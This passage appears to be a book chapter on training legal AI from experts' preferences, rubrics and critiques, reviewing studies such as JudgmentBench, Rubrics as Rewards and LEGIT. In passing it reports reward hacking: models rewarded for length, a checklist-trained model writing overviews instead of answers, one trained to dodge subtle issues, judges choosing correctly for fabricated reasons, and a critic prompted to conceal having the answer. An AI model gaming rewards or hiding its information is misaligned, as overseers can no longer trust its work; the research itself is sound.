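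Steging and colleagues recommend checking for this by having experts help design a test for each condition that should matter, and adjusting the training data if a test fails. For the supplier's contract, somebody could prepare two well-written answers that differ only in whether they mention the insurance, and see whether their scores differ. The lawyer wouldn't need to state a rule or a weight, but somebody would still have to suspect that insurance mattered. That is easy here, but much harder for whatever made the lawyer uneasy about the clause.

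## Asking experts to compare instead of explain

A lawyer who feels uneasy about a clause but can't say why can still read two versions and pick the better one. This is the main argument for collecting preferences. If the unease affects which version the lawyer picks, enough of those picks should contain information about it that no interview would have produced.

The idea goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. Thurstone had observed that people tell two things apart more reliably than they put a value on one thing alone. His explanation was that a thing makes a slightly different impression each time somebody judges it, so people sometimes pick the weaker of two things, especially when the two are close. The share of people who pick each one therefore shows roughly how far apart they are. The Bradley–Terry formula works on the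 same principle with a slightly different curve. Thurstone also applied the method to moral opinions by asking students which of two crimes was more serious.

Examiners later used comparison for work that is hard to mark, such as essays. A teacher reads two essays and chooses the better one, and a program turns many such choices into a scale. According to the research that Yang and colleagues review, comparing essays can be more reliable than scoring them against a rubric and demands less of the teacher. It can also capture qualities that are hard to specify beforehand, such as creativity and persuasiveness. Yang and colleagues add that under either method, judges can agree because they all respond to the same surface features, so agreement alone doesn't show that they are responding to quality.

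### A test with 51 lawyers

Yang and colleagues created *JudgmentBench* in 2026 to test the two methods against each other in law. They needed to know which answers were really better, but using either method to decide would have favoured that method. So they had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers at three intended levels of quality, called excellent, good and intermediate, for each of 30 tasks from large-firm practice. The prompt set the level on six dimensions at once: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A lawyer with more than 30 years' experience thought the answers differed much as work by associates, a law firm's more junior lawyers, does.

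As a further check, GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels and preferred the higher one in 69 and 67 of 100 cases. This showed that comparing could detect the differences between levels, but it didn't test whether scoring could.

The 51 lawyers had between 3 and 35 years' experience, with a median of 10. Eleven worked at two large US firms, and the rest came through Snorkel AI, a data company. On each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three against the rubric or compared them in pairs, with the method alternating from one task to the next. Lawyers could not declare a tie when comparing.

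| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judgments | 1,530 | 1,539 |
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the higher level | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

The win rate is the share of pairs in which the higher-level output won the comparison or received the higher rubric score, with tied scores counting as half a win.

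Comparing two outputs took about 40% as long as scoring one with a rubric, not counting the time spent writing the rubrics. How much time this saves depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs form three pairs, but ten form 45, and comparing all 45 at the median speed would take longer than scoring each of the ten once. In practice, experts don't need to compare every pair, since a program can pick the most informative ones.

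### Why the two measures differ so much

The rubrics look almost useless when measured by rank correlation, but only somewhat worse than comparison when measured by win rate. The two figures come from the same judgments and differ partly because they use different scales and partly because only the rank correlation pools the lawyers' judgments before checking them.

For three levels, Spearman's rank correlation is

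ρ = 1 − Σd²/4

where d is the gap between a level's intended rank and the rank it received. The correct order gives 1, swapping two neighbouring levels gives 0.5, and the reverse order gives −1. Pure guessing averages 0, whereas guessing gives a win rate of 0.5. If lawyers had put 25 of the 30 tasks in perfect order and swapped two neighbours in the other five, the average would have been 0.917, which is close to the result for comparison.

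Pooling fairly weak individual judgments produced a highly accurate ranking. On average, 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer were right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time. The actual majority was right 91% of the time, averaged over the three pairs of levels.

The same calculation for the rubrics starts from 54% and gives about 64%, but the actual figure was 57%. More lawyers would not necessarily have helped. Yang and colleagues point out that as scores accumulate, their average settles on the order the rubric implies. If the rubric leaves out what makes the excellent version better, the scores won't reflect it, however many lawyers apply the rubric faithfully.

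A developer who trains on thousands of preferences is also pooling them, so the higher figure is arguably more relevant. But pooling only removes errors that differ from lawyer to lawyer. If most lawyers make the same mistake, pooling makes the wrong answer look certain.

### How much of the preference was for length

Length could have influenced the lawyers' choices, because the higher-level output was the longer one in 99.3% of the comparisons. The excellent version typically had about twice as many words as the intermediate one. But the lawyers didn't always pick the longer document. If they had, they would have matched the intended order 99% of the time instead of 67%.

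To find out how much, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers return to 300 of the pairs they had already judged. The excellent output stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker one, aiming to reverse the difference in length. For example, if the excellent output had 2,000 words and the intermediate one 1,000, the new intermediate one would have about 3,000. The lawyers' preference for the excellent output fell from 70.3% to 43.7%, so they now slightly favoured the weaker level.

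A simple model splits the original preference into a part that goes with length, L, and a remainder, Q:

before: 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after: 50 + Q − L = 43.7

Solving the two equations gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0. Length therefore accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above chance, or about 66%. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval of about 44% to 94% that leaves out some of the uncertainty.

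The model assumes that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it, and that the new version differs from the old one only in length. The second assumption is doubtful. When a memo grows from 1,000 to 3,000 words, some of the added text may be analysis that the client needed. In that case, part of the estimated effect of length is really an effect of quality. The added text might instead be padding, in which case the lawyers were rewarding length in spite of it.

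The size of the gap in length had little effect on the lawyers' preferences. They preferred the higher level in 64% of the original pairs with the smallest gap and in 66% of those with the largest. Perhaps they took the longer document to be more thorough, with little regard for how much longer it was. Yang and colleagues suggest that relying on such shortcuts may also partly explain why comparing was so fast.

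Whichever reading is right, the original choices are risky training data. A reward model that learned only to score longer answers higher would have put 99% of these pairs in the intended order, and the language model trained on its scores would have learned to write longer memos.

### Whether tacit knowledge explains the advantage

Yang and colleagues offer two explanations for the advantage of comparison. The first, from Thurstone, is that telling two things apart is easier than valuing one alone. The second is that lawyers recognise qualities, such as strategic judgment, that they can't easily list, so a rubric misses them. Yang and colleagues say their study can't settle which explanation is right, but some of the results are relevant.

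If tacit knowledge were the main cause, comparison should help the most experienced lawyers most, since they have had the most time to acquire it. The win rates point the other way:

| Years of experience | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0.746 | 0.649 |
| 4–7 | 0.743 | 0.555 |
| 8–11 | 0.675 | 0.555 |
| 12–15 | 0.686 | 0.514 |
| 16–19 | 0.637 | 0.550 |
| 20 or more | 0.557 | 0.506 |

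The seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience gained only about five points from comparing, and their comparisons were not much better than chance. With so few lawyers, this could be an accident. Measured by rank correlation, the advantage of comparing was smallest for the three least experienced lawyers, who had completed very few tasks.

The result could also be compatible with tacit knowledge. The study counts every choice of a lower-level output as an error. But a partner who has watched clients ignore long memos may prefer a shorter, lower-level one for a good reason that she can't fully explain. Her choice would lower the win rate even though it reflects the knowledge that comparison is supposed to capture. The study's method can't separate such choices from careless ones.

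The results for language models are stronger evidence against the tacit-knowledge explanation. Yang and colleagues had eight models judge outputs by both methods, and all of them did better by comparing. Claude Opus 4.8 reached a win rate of 0.890 by comparison and 0.465 with the rubrics, a far bigger gap than the lawyers'. A model may have picked up some professional taste from lawyers' writing, but it has never practiced law. It seems more likely that these rubrics were bad at detecting differences between the outputs, whoever applied them.

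Other results support this. When lawyers scored two outputs of different levels on the same positive criterion, they gave them equal points about three-quarters of the time. In the remaining cases, the higher-level output scored better only slightly more often than it scored worse. Even excellent outputs scored better than intermediate ones in only 14.1% of comparisons and worse in 10.5%. One task had only two criteria, which leaves little room to separate three levels. In five rubrics the researchers examined more closely, most items concerned completeness. If all three versions of a memo mention a filing deadline, all three earn the point, even if only one explains the consequences of missing it.

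Penalties caused a further problem for GPT-5.4. It gave better outputs more positive points but also deducted more points from them, perhaps because a longer answer contains more to object to. Without the deductions, its average scores ranked the excellent level above the intermediate one on 83% of tasks instead of 37%. Removing the deductions made little difference for the lawyers.

Nagl, who defends rubrics for exams, objects that nobody had validated these rubrics against graded answers. Real answers also differ in which issues they address, which rubrics record well. The levels in *JudgmentBench* rose or fell on all six dimensions together, so an overall impression was enough to separate them. Yang and colleagues tested answers that were strong on some dimensions and weak on others and found a similar advantage for comparison, but only GPT-5.4 judged those answers. Nagl cites a study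 of four US law-school finals in which GPT-5's grades closely tracked the professors' when it had their rubrics, and comparing scripts in pairs with the rubric brought no further improvement.

The study therefore supports the claim that comparing two outputs is easier and faster than scoring them with a mediocre rubric. It gives much weaker support to the claim that comparison captures what lawyers know but can't put into words.

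### One choice, two reasons

Even when a preference reflects tacit knowledge, the record of it leaves out a lot. Suppose the owner of the software company needs to email the customer about the indemnity clause. Draft C proposes a limit of twelve months' fees and is only a few lines long. Draft D proposes a limit of £1 million and spends two pages explaining the company's finances and its lack of insurance. Two lawyers read the drafts, and both prefer Draft C.

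The first lawyer likes Draft C's low limit because the customer will bargain it upwards anyway. The second thinks the low limit is a mistake that will annoy the customer, but a much less serious one than admitting in writing that the company couldn't pay a large claim. The two records are identical even though the lawyers disagree about the limit.

A numerical example shows why this matters for training. Suppose each lawyer's score for a draft is the points it earns for a low limit plus the points it earns for being a short email. Draft E is also a few lines long but proposes a limit of £1 million.

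| | Low limit | Short email | Draft C minus Draft D | Draft C minus Draft E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lawyer | +2 | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Second lawyer | −1 | +3 | +2 | −1 |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each lawyer has a 0.88 probability of choosing Draft C over Draft D. Between Drafts C and E, the first lawyer still has a 0.88 probability of choosing Draft C, but the second has a 0.73 probability of choosing Draft E. A reward model trained only on the first comparison can fit it perfectly with either set of points, or with many others. Asking the lawyers to compare Drafts C and E would distinguish the two sets and take each lawyer about two minutes. But, as with Bench-Capon's near-misses, someone has to suspect that the limit matters before asking the question.

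The record also leaves out when the preference applies. The second lawyer might welcome a frank explanation if the customer were an old friend of the owner, but a vote for Draft C doesn't show that the choice depended on who would read the email.

A preference also doesn't show whether either draft meets an absolute standard. Both might be so bad that a competent lawyer would send neither. The instructions in *JudgmentBench* told lawyers to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss", so a guess and a strong conviction look the same in the data. (It would take many votes on the same pair to reveal the difference.) A reward model trained on preferences also lacks an absolute standard because, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, its training fixes only the differences between scores for the same question. A score of 3 for an answer about indemnities and 1 for an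 answer about leases therefore doesn't mean that the first is better advice. Nagl notes that examiners have the same problem, because comparing candidates yields no grade that would still hold in a different group.

This matters more to someone who has to decide whether either of two models is fit to advise a client, though it isn't a serious problem for someone who only wants to know which one lawyers prefer.

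### Training on rubrics and checklists

The evidence so far concerns judging finished answers. Training is different because it shifts the model's answers toward whatever scores higher. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models built from preferences tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, and they propose training on rubrics directly.

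The experiments covered medicine and science. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 items, usually from a reference answer, and labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model under training, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question. An LLM judge scored them, and training made the answers with above-average scores more likely. In one version, the judge checked each item separately and a formula added up the weighted results. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark from 1 to 10.

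The single mark worked better overall. This is curious because the method aims to break quality into explicit parts, and a single mark is again an overall impression. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than training on a judge's marks without a rubric. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the gain was up to 7%.

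In a further experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained on some of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others:

| What the model learned from | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| One mark per answer, no rubric | 23.9% |
| One mark per answer, with a reference answer to compare | 31.7% |
| Rubrics a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics physicians wrote | 34.8% |
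| Rubrics a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

The last two rows matter for tacit knowledge. Rubrics that a model wrote from good answers were about as useful as rubrics that physicians wrote. An expert who can write a good answer but can't list what makes it good might therefore leave the list to a model, without having to compare answers. However, Yang and colleagues doubt that this carries over to law, because medicine and science have unusually clean reference answers, whereas lawyers often dispute theirs. Leaving the pitfalls out of the rubrics made no difference to the score, and Gunjal and colleagues suggest that anticipating a model's worst mistakes may take human intuition.

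Their study doesn't show whether rubrics are better than preferences, because none of its baselines was a reward model trained on preferences. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports such a comparison, though with ordinary instructions instead of expert work. A language model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 instructions, and a judge, sometimes with the help of a small program, scored pairs of answers against it. The researchers then trained a model with direct preference optimization, using the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. For comparison, they also trained the same model on pairs ranked by two leading reward models.

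Only the checklists improved the model on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which counts how many of an instruction's requirements an answer meets, the checklists raised the score from 78.1 to 84.1, while the reward models raised it to 82.0 and 83.5. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's, one of the reward models scored highest by a large margin. In early runs with the checklists, the model sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer, and the researchers had to add a general requirement to every checklist to stop it.

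### Working back from choices to criteria

Preferences can also be used to build a rubric. If a lawyer can choose but can't explain why, a program might find criteria that account for the choices. This goes further than Split-Up, which learned weights from decided cases but needed experts to name the factors.

In *Auto-Rubric* (2025), a language model proposes criteria that might explain why one answer in a pair was chosen. It tests whether a judge using those criteria makes the same choice, and revises them if not. A second stage reduces the criteria from all the pairs to a small set that covers as much of the original collection as possible. *CDRRM* (2026) derives criteria by contrasting the chosen answer with the rejected one. In *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), training adjusts a bank of criteria and their weights so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones by a clear margin,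 then looks for difficult pairs and refines the bank. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trains one model to write rubrics and another to judge with them, so that the verdicts match the recorded preferences.

Criteria that a model writes for itself can make its judgments worse. In *C2* (2026), a reward model that already reasoned before choosing became less accurate when it also used its own rubrics. The paper proposes training on both helpful and misleading rubrics, presumably so that the model learns not to rely on every rubric. With this training, an 8-billion-parameter model did as well as one that used rubrics from a model four times its size.

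All these methods test a criterion by whether it reproduces the experts' choices, and a criterion can do that without being any expert's reason for choosing. "Is longer than the other answer" would predict about two-thirds of the lawyers' choices in *JudgmentBench*. For the email to the customer, "proposes a low limit" and "is brief" would both pass, although the first is the opposite of what one of the lawyers thought. Still, a written criterion has a big advantage over the weights inside a reward model, because a lawyer can read "is longer than the other answer" and cross it out. The second lawyer, who might never have volunteered a view on limits, could object at once to a rubric that rewarded low ones. Used this way, the derived rubric is a set of guesses about the experts, which is roughly how Waterman and Peterson recommended using the rules in LDS.

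### Legal reward models without lawyers' choices

The most relevant training study in law is *LexReward* (Cai, Dai and colleagues, 2026). With help from legal experts, Cai and colleagues wrote rubrics for Chinese legal answers that covered style, legal elements such as facts and statutes, and the chain of reasoning. Answers of different quality often received the same rubric score, a weakness also found in the lawyers' scores in *JudgmentBench*. Cai and colleagues therefore paired answers with different rubric scores and trained reward models on the pairs.

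Reinforcement learning with these reward models improved a model that had already learned from example answers. Its average score on five tasks concerning legal elements rose from 60.6 to 66.7, but its reasoning score rose only from 56.0 to 56.4. The reward models also usually picked better answers than the rubrics used to label their training data. They can do this because they give continuous scores, which can separate answers that the rubric ties. But no lawyer compared the answers, so whatever the experts left out of the rubrics was also missing from the labels, and the method can't recover their tacit knowledge.

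Cai and colleagues also tested reward models trained on general preferences. When picking the best of five answers on legal elements, one averaged 68.0, compared with 60.3 for the legal rubrics. Another from the same series, built on a different language model, averaged only 57.6. The underlying model evidently mattered at least as much as the choice between rubrics and preferences.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LegalRewardBench*, had less success with training. They collected 1,331 pairs of Chinese legal answers to test how well reward models choose the better one, and trained some of their own on about 39,000 other pairs, which GPT-5.2 had scored against reference answers. These are the percentages of correct choices:

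| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Trained to output a score | 73.0 | 72.6 |
| Trained to explain and choose | 79.0 | 70.8 |
| No extra training, but given a reference answer | 82.3 | 71.1 |

Training helped the weaker model but did little for the stronger one, and one version of the training made the stronger model worse. Claude Opus 4.7, a general model not specially trained for this task, reached 86.9%. Huang and colleagues also had models write a rubric before choosing. This did not consistently help and lowered one model's score by almost nine points, probably because the rubrics used generic criteria such as clarity.

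The benchmark isn't a good test of tacit knowledge either. The researchers used a rubric or a fixed rule to pick the better answer in each pair, and kept the pair only if a human annotator, also working from the rubric, agreed. If an annotator preferred the other answer for a reason nobody had written down, they discarded the pair.

No published study seems to have trained one model on lawyers' preferences and another on their rubrics for the same legal tasks. Yang and colleagues chose not to attempt it, but their data would allow a small version, which would train a separate reward model on each kind of judgment and test both on held-out tasks. The experiment would have to control for length, since the model trained on preferences might score higher only because its answers are longer. It would also need a way to decide which model's answers were better. HealthBench scores answers by rubric,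 which suits a model trained on rubrics, and AlpacaEval scores them by preference, where the checklists lost. *JudgmentBench* built quality differences into its answers, which would work for testing the reward models but not for judging the new answers that a trained model writes.

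## Critiques: whether stated reasons are the reasons that decided

A critique gives a reason for a preference. If the two lawyers who picked Draft C of the email had each added a line saying why, the developer would know that they disagreed about the limit. But this assumes that the lawyers know why they picked it. Perhaps both disliked reading Draft D's two pages and thought of a more respectable reason when asked.

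How an expert reaches a conclusion can differ from how the expert justifies it. In a 1929 article, the American judge Joseph Hutcheson described studying a case, brooding over it and waiting for a hunch about the right result. A decision reached this way can still be good, just as a mathematical proof can be valid even if its author guessed the theorem first. But in law, unlike mathematics, a good lawyer can often write a respectable argument for either side, so even a sound argument in a judgment may be little evidence of why the judge decided that way.

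### Why a legal decision needs its reasons

Bench-Capon (1989) argues in *Deep Models, Normative Reasoning and Legal Expert Systems* that a legal decision is "valueless without the argument which leads to it", whereas a patient can accept a diagnosis without its explanation. He also gives the example of a mechanic's tip that if a car won't start and its headlights don't work, the battery is probably flat. The tip works whether or not the mechanic understands the electrics. Bench-Capon then imagines immigration officials who have become very good at guessing citizenship from accent, dress and bearing. However accurate they were, nobody could use a program built from their knowledge to apply citizenship law, because accent and dress have no legal force.

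A court's reasons have authority even if they didn't cause the decision. Suppose a judge finds Peter's house hard to heat because she feels sorry for him, but writes that its solid walls have no insulation. The benefits department can appeal against her written reason, and the next pensioner with uninsulated walls can rely on it, but neither can use her sympathy. A doctor's explanation of a diagnosis has no such authority, because it can't change which disease the patient has.

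The legal ground also matters for getting later cases right. *Hierarchical formalizations* (Routen and Bench-Capon, 1991) discusses a British pension for people who were already over pensionable age, 65 for men and 60 for women, on 5 July 1948. In August 1978 an expert might have said that it went to men over 95 and women over 90. That was true at the time, but entitlement legally depends on date of birth. Within a year, a program using the expert's rule would have wrongly accepted men who had been only 64 on the qualifying date.

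### What a list of rules explains

Expert systems typically explained an answer by listing the rules that had fired, meaning those whose conditions the facts satisfied. For the software supplier, these were Rule 1 and Rule 3, which compares the limit with a year's revenue. Such a list is a completely accurate account of how the system reached its answer, and neither a judge nor a neural network can give as good an account of how they reached theirs.

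A lawyer would instead say that a single claim could bankrupt the company. That is presumably why somebody wrote Rule 3, but the rule doesn't contain that reason. In the early 1980s the computer scientist William Clancey found the same problem in MYCIN, a medical expert system. One of its rules advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug can stain growing teeth, but the program could only repeat the rule.

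The list also stops where the user supplied the judgment. In British social security law, a late claim succeeds only if the claimant had "good cause" for the delay. Bench-Capon explains that being ill at home counts, unless the claimant lives with someone who could reasonably have sent the claim. Case law might establish that a twelve-year-old could have posted it and a three-year-old couldn't, but leave open the case of a claimant who lives with a six-year-old. A lawyer would argue about how much responsibility a six-year-old can take and how far away the post box is. The program would explain that there was good cause because the user had entered "yes".

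Rules that follow a statute closely do better, because each step corresponds to a section, and citing the section is a proper legal argument. But the explanation still depends on how the programmer arranges the rules. The Housing Act 1985 defines a secure tenancy in one subsection and makes it subject to exceptions scattered through the Act. Routen and Bench-Capon point out that a programmer could combine all the exceptions into one long rule. The answers would be the same, but the explanation would cite a rule that isn't in the Act. Split-Up's developers instead gave users a justification that didn't depend on how the program had reached its figure.

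### Turning comments into training data

Using a critique to revise the answer depends less on the expert's self-knowledge than any other use does, because other people can check whether the new version is better. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026) tried this on model-written briefs about companies in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, to build data for evaluating models. They collected 3,853 critiques from 411 finance professionals, who compared three answers at a time, voted for the best, and wrote what they liked about it and what would improve it. A language model then revised the answers in two ways, either following the written critiques or guessing the reasons from the votes alone.

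A hundred other professionals judged the results without knowing which version was which. Both kinds of revision beat the answers the first group had liked best, mostly where those answers had been fairly weak. Overall, revisions based on the experts' written critiques did about as well as revisions based on reasons a model had guessed from the votes. The critiques led to improvements that drew more on knowledge of finance, while the guessed reasons did more to remove irrelevant content.

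*Critique-RL* (2025) lists among earlier work on fine-tuning critics a 2022 study in which William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. The researchers also saw signs that the models had relevant knowledge they left out of their critiques, which is close to what Polanyi said about people. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for computer code. People inserted bugs into code and then described them as if they had just found them. Their descriptions were reliable because they had planted the bugs themselves. A lawyer could similarly add an imaginary court decision to a good memo and then describe the error. The critic caught many bugs, but it also reported some that didn't exist.

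Imitating human critiques seems to be a poor way to train a reward model that writes a critique of two answers and then chooses between them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such models in *EnGRICH*, using 60,000 pairs of answers, of which 12,000 came with a human critique. The table gives average scores on seven tests of choosing the better answer.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
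| None | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating the human critiques | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Reward for the right choice | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| Reward for the right choice and for covering key points | 69.2 | 70.3 |

The imitating models had fewer examples to learn from, but this only partly explains their results. Another method reached 65.9 and 66.6 by using the same 12,000 critiques to reward agreement with the human's reasons.

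In the most successful version, a language model first breaks each human critique into key points. A second model learns to write such points for pairs that have no critique, and a third checks a new critique against them. If the critique gets *m* points right, leaves out *u* and gets *e* wrong, its score is

2*m* / (2*m* + *u* + 2*e*)

The lawyer's critique of Answer B might contain four points: the court decision doesn't exist, the clause isn't normal for a supplier this size, the supplier would pay for the customer's mistakes, and the limit should be lower. A model's critique scores 4/7, or about 0.57, if it mentions the invented decision and the customer's mistakes but calls the clause normal and omits the lower limit. The model gets credit for this only if it also chose the right answer.

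Comments can also yield general criteria. Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, had a model infer a rubric from comments in the margins of drafts, then tested whether the rubric helped predict comments on other drafts. Over nine tasks, the average score rose from 2.9 to 4.9 out of 10. But only two of the tasks used naturally occurring human comments, and their scores rose less, from 3.0 to 3.4 and from 8.0 to 8.7. In the other seven, the researchers had derived the comments from an existing rubric, whereas real reviewers may not have even a tacit one.

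### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

A model that chooses between two answers can be right half the time by luck, whatever critique it writes first. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' critiques with human ones and found flawed critiques behind 26% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% by a small model built for such judgments. This hardly ever happened in mathematics, where bad working rarely leads to the right answer.

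Rewarding a model only for its choice can make its reasons worse. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) breaks human explanations into separate reasons and counts how many of them a model also gives. In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a game called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the same answer as the human. o3 gave three of the human's four reasons, including that the other answer broke the limit and never named the game, while o3-mini gave none and praised the emojis instead.

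They then trained a model with a reward for the right choice alone. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%, and it gave fewer of the human reasons than before training. Apparently the model had learned to choose without checking the answers closely. When they rewarded only the reasons, the model made choices that contradicted the reasons it had just written. Multiplying the two rewards, so that the model got no reward unless both its choice and its reasons were good, nearly eliminated the one-sided praise and improved the choices. On JudgeBench, a test of hard comparisons, the larger of two models scored 82.0% with both rewards and 75.7% with the reward for choices alone.

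This is good evidence that human reasons are worth collecting, but it doesn't show that the trained model chooses for the reasons it gives. The reward depends on a good list and a correct choice, and a model can produce both without deriving one from the other. The standard is also a set of justifications. If annotators explain their choices as badly as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did, a model that matches them has learned what people say when asked for a reason. That could still be useful in law, where how people can justify a decision matters so much.

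### Critics who know more than the model

An expert's correction can be right and still be bad training data, because the expert may have used information the model didn't have. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) studied how clinicians edited notes that an AI product had drafted from their conversations with patients. Across 30,000 visits, it estimated that more than 45% of the edited notes had at least one change that nothing in the model's input supported. The clinician might have seen a new test result or spoken to a colleague.

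Real edits aren't public, so Jeong and colleagues simulated some from hospital records and trained models on them. Training on the raw edits brought the drafts closer to what clinicians write, but also increased unsupported content. Removing the unsupported edits and those that reflected personal style kept much of the improvement and largely avoided that increase. A similar problem could arise in law. If a lawyer adds "your insurer has confirmed that it won't pay" after a phone call, a model trained on that edit without a record of the call may learn to report confirmations from insurers without evidence.

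Some developers deliberately give the critic extra knowledge. In *Citrus* (2025), a medical language model project, one critic's prompt includes the correct final answer, along with instructions to assess a doctor's reasoning objectively and not to mention having had the answer. This is rationalisation by design, because the critic knows the required conclusion before it reads the reasoning. The extra knowledge can still help. In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026), a model criticised the actions of smaller models, whose success fell by 7.5% on average without the critic's inside information about the task. A critic that knows the answer is better at spotting a wrong step, but its critique can make the right step look more obvious than it was.

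Clinicians' ratings suggest that reasons can improve while the conclusion stays wrong. In *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026), three clinicians rated a small model's explanations from before and after training, without knowing which was which. Where training had corrected the answer, the rating for accuracy and completeness rose by 2.18 points and the rating for clarity by 0.85. Where the answer was wrong both before and after training, accuracy and completeness rose by only 0.42, but clarity rose by 0.91. Some of those explanations may have been medically better, but a reader who judged them by clarity would have had more reason to trust the wrong answers after training.

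Using models to filter experts' reasons has a different risk. *MedPRMBench* (2026) had physicians correct medical reasoning and record why. Three language models then voted on whether the corrections were justified, and the researchers dropped 1,600 of the 14,981 annotations because they lost the vote. This presumably removed some careless work, but it may also have removed the most valuable cases, where the physician knew better than all three models.

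### LEGIT and the reasons courts publish

Lawyers' comments have also helped to diagnose models' weaknesses. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), experts commented on 104 answers. When the models had seen sample answers first, the share of answers criticized for their format fell from 28% to 6%, but the share criticized for weak application of the law to the facts fell only from 36% to 31%. The models evidently picked up the form of a legal argument more easily than its substance. Karp and colleagues similarly found that the Polish exam committee identified many legal and logical weaknesses in its feedback, while GPT-4o's feedback was mostly about surface features.

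Comments like these are expensive to collect, whereas courts already publish their reasons. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025) turns 24,406 Korean judgments into criteria for judging a reasoning trace, the text a model writes before giving its answer. The dataset, called LEGIT, covers civil and administrative cases but excludes those where the result depends on a judge's discretion, such as claims for damages.

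A language model converts each judgment into a tree. At the top are the plaintiff's claim and the court's final order. Each branch below contains one party's argument and the court's conclusion on it, and may divide again. In one case, a family claims on a life insurance policy after a man's death. The insurer's duty to pay depends on whether the death was a sudden, fortuitous and external accident. Whether it was external depends on whether the man choked or died of an existing illness. Lee and colleagues compare working down the tree to backward chaining, the method the inference engine used on the supplier's contract. The model then reviewed each tree to correct its mistakes, and the researchers checked the 300 test cases by hand.

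An LLM judge then scores a trace out of 10. With *N* issues below the top of the tree, of which the trace mentions *c* and decides *r* as the court did, the score is

5 (if the final order is right) + 2*c*/*N* + 3*r*/*N*

A trace that predicts the right order, mentions four of five issues, and gets three of them right scores 5 + 1.6 + 1.8 = 8.4.

To test the criteria, seven Korean lawyers in two separate groups scored answers to 44 cases. The groups' scores agreed at 0.87 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The stronger commercial models agreed with the lawyers at 0.62 to 0.74. Among smaller models used as judges, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 reached 0.53 and the 4-billion-parameter version only 0.20. Lee and colleagues examined one model more closely and found it too lenient, because it accepted legal concepts that were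 similar to the court's but not the same.

The lawyers' agreement is impressive, but their task was fairly narrow. They checked whether a trace mentioned an issue and matched the court's conclusion on it, but didn't assess whether the reasoning was good. Half the score depends only on the final order. The facts given to the models also came from the judgments, and judges have usually decided which facts matter by the time they write one. A model that reproduces the tree has reproduced the court's justification, which doesn't show how the court reached its decision.

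Lee and colleagues also used the scores to train the small Gemma model, and used a different LLM judge for the final test. The model's average score rose from 4.02 to 4.77, almost the level of a model nearly seven times its size without this training. Rewarding only the final order raised the average to 4.31 and, surprisingly, produced fewer correct orders than rewarding the whole tree. The court's reasons were therefore useful for predicting its decisions, whether or not they caused those decisions. Each version was trained only once, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

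The trained model also mentioned fewer of the issues, even though the formula gives points for raising an issue the model gets wrong. Lee and colleagues think that the model avoided subtle issues because a mistake on one tends to spoil the conclusion that depends on it more than leaving the issue out would. Leaving out such issues is sensible when predicting a court order but bad when advising a client, who may need to hear about an argument that will probably fail. Giving the model relevant statutes and precedents raised its score by about 0.4 and improved its coverage of issues.

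### When a misreported reason still helps

Suppose the lawyer rejected Answer B because of its breezy tone, but wrote that it cites a court decision that doesn't exist. The critique is false as an account of the lawyer's thinking, but it identifies a real error that anyone with a legal database can confirm, and a model that learns from it to check citations has learned something useful. A misreported reason does little harm if others can check the criticism without asking the lawyer again, by looking up a source or by having other lawyers compare the revised answer with the original.

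A critique such as "This shows poor commercial judgment" can't be checked by looking something up, so its value depends on whether the lawyer was responding to a real problem with the answer's commercial judgment. If the lawyer only disliked the tone, a model trained on many such comments may learn to criticize commercial judgment whenever an answer has a similar tone. The risk is greatest when training rewards critiques for how convincing their reasons look, or when the lawyer relied on facts that the model never had.

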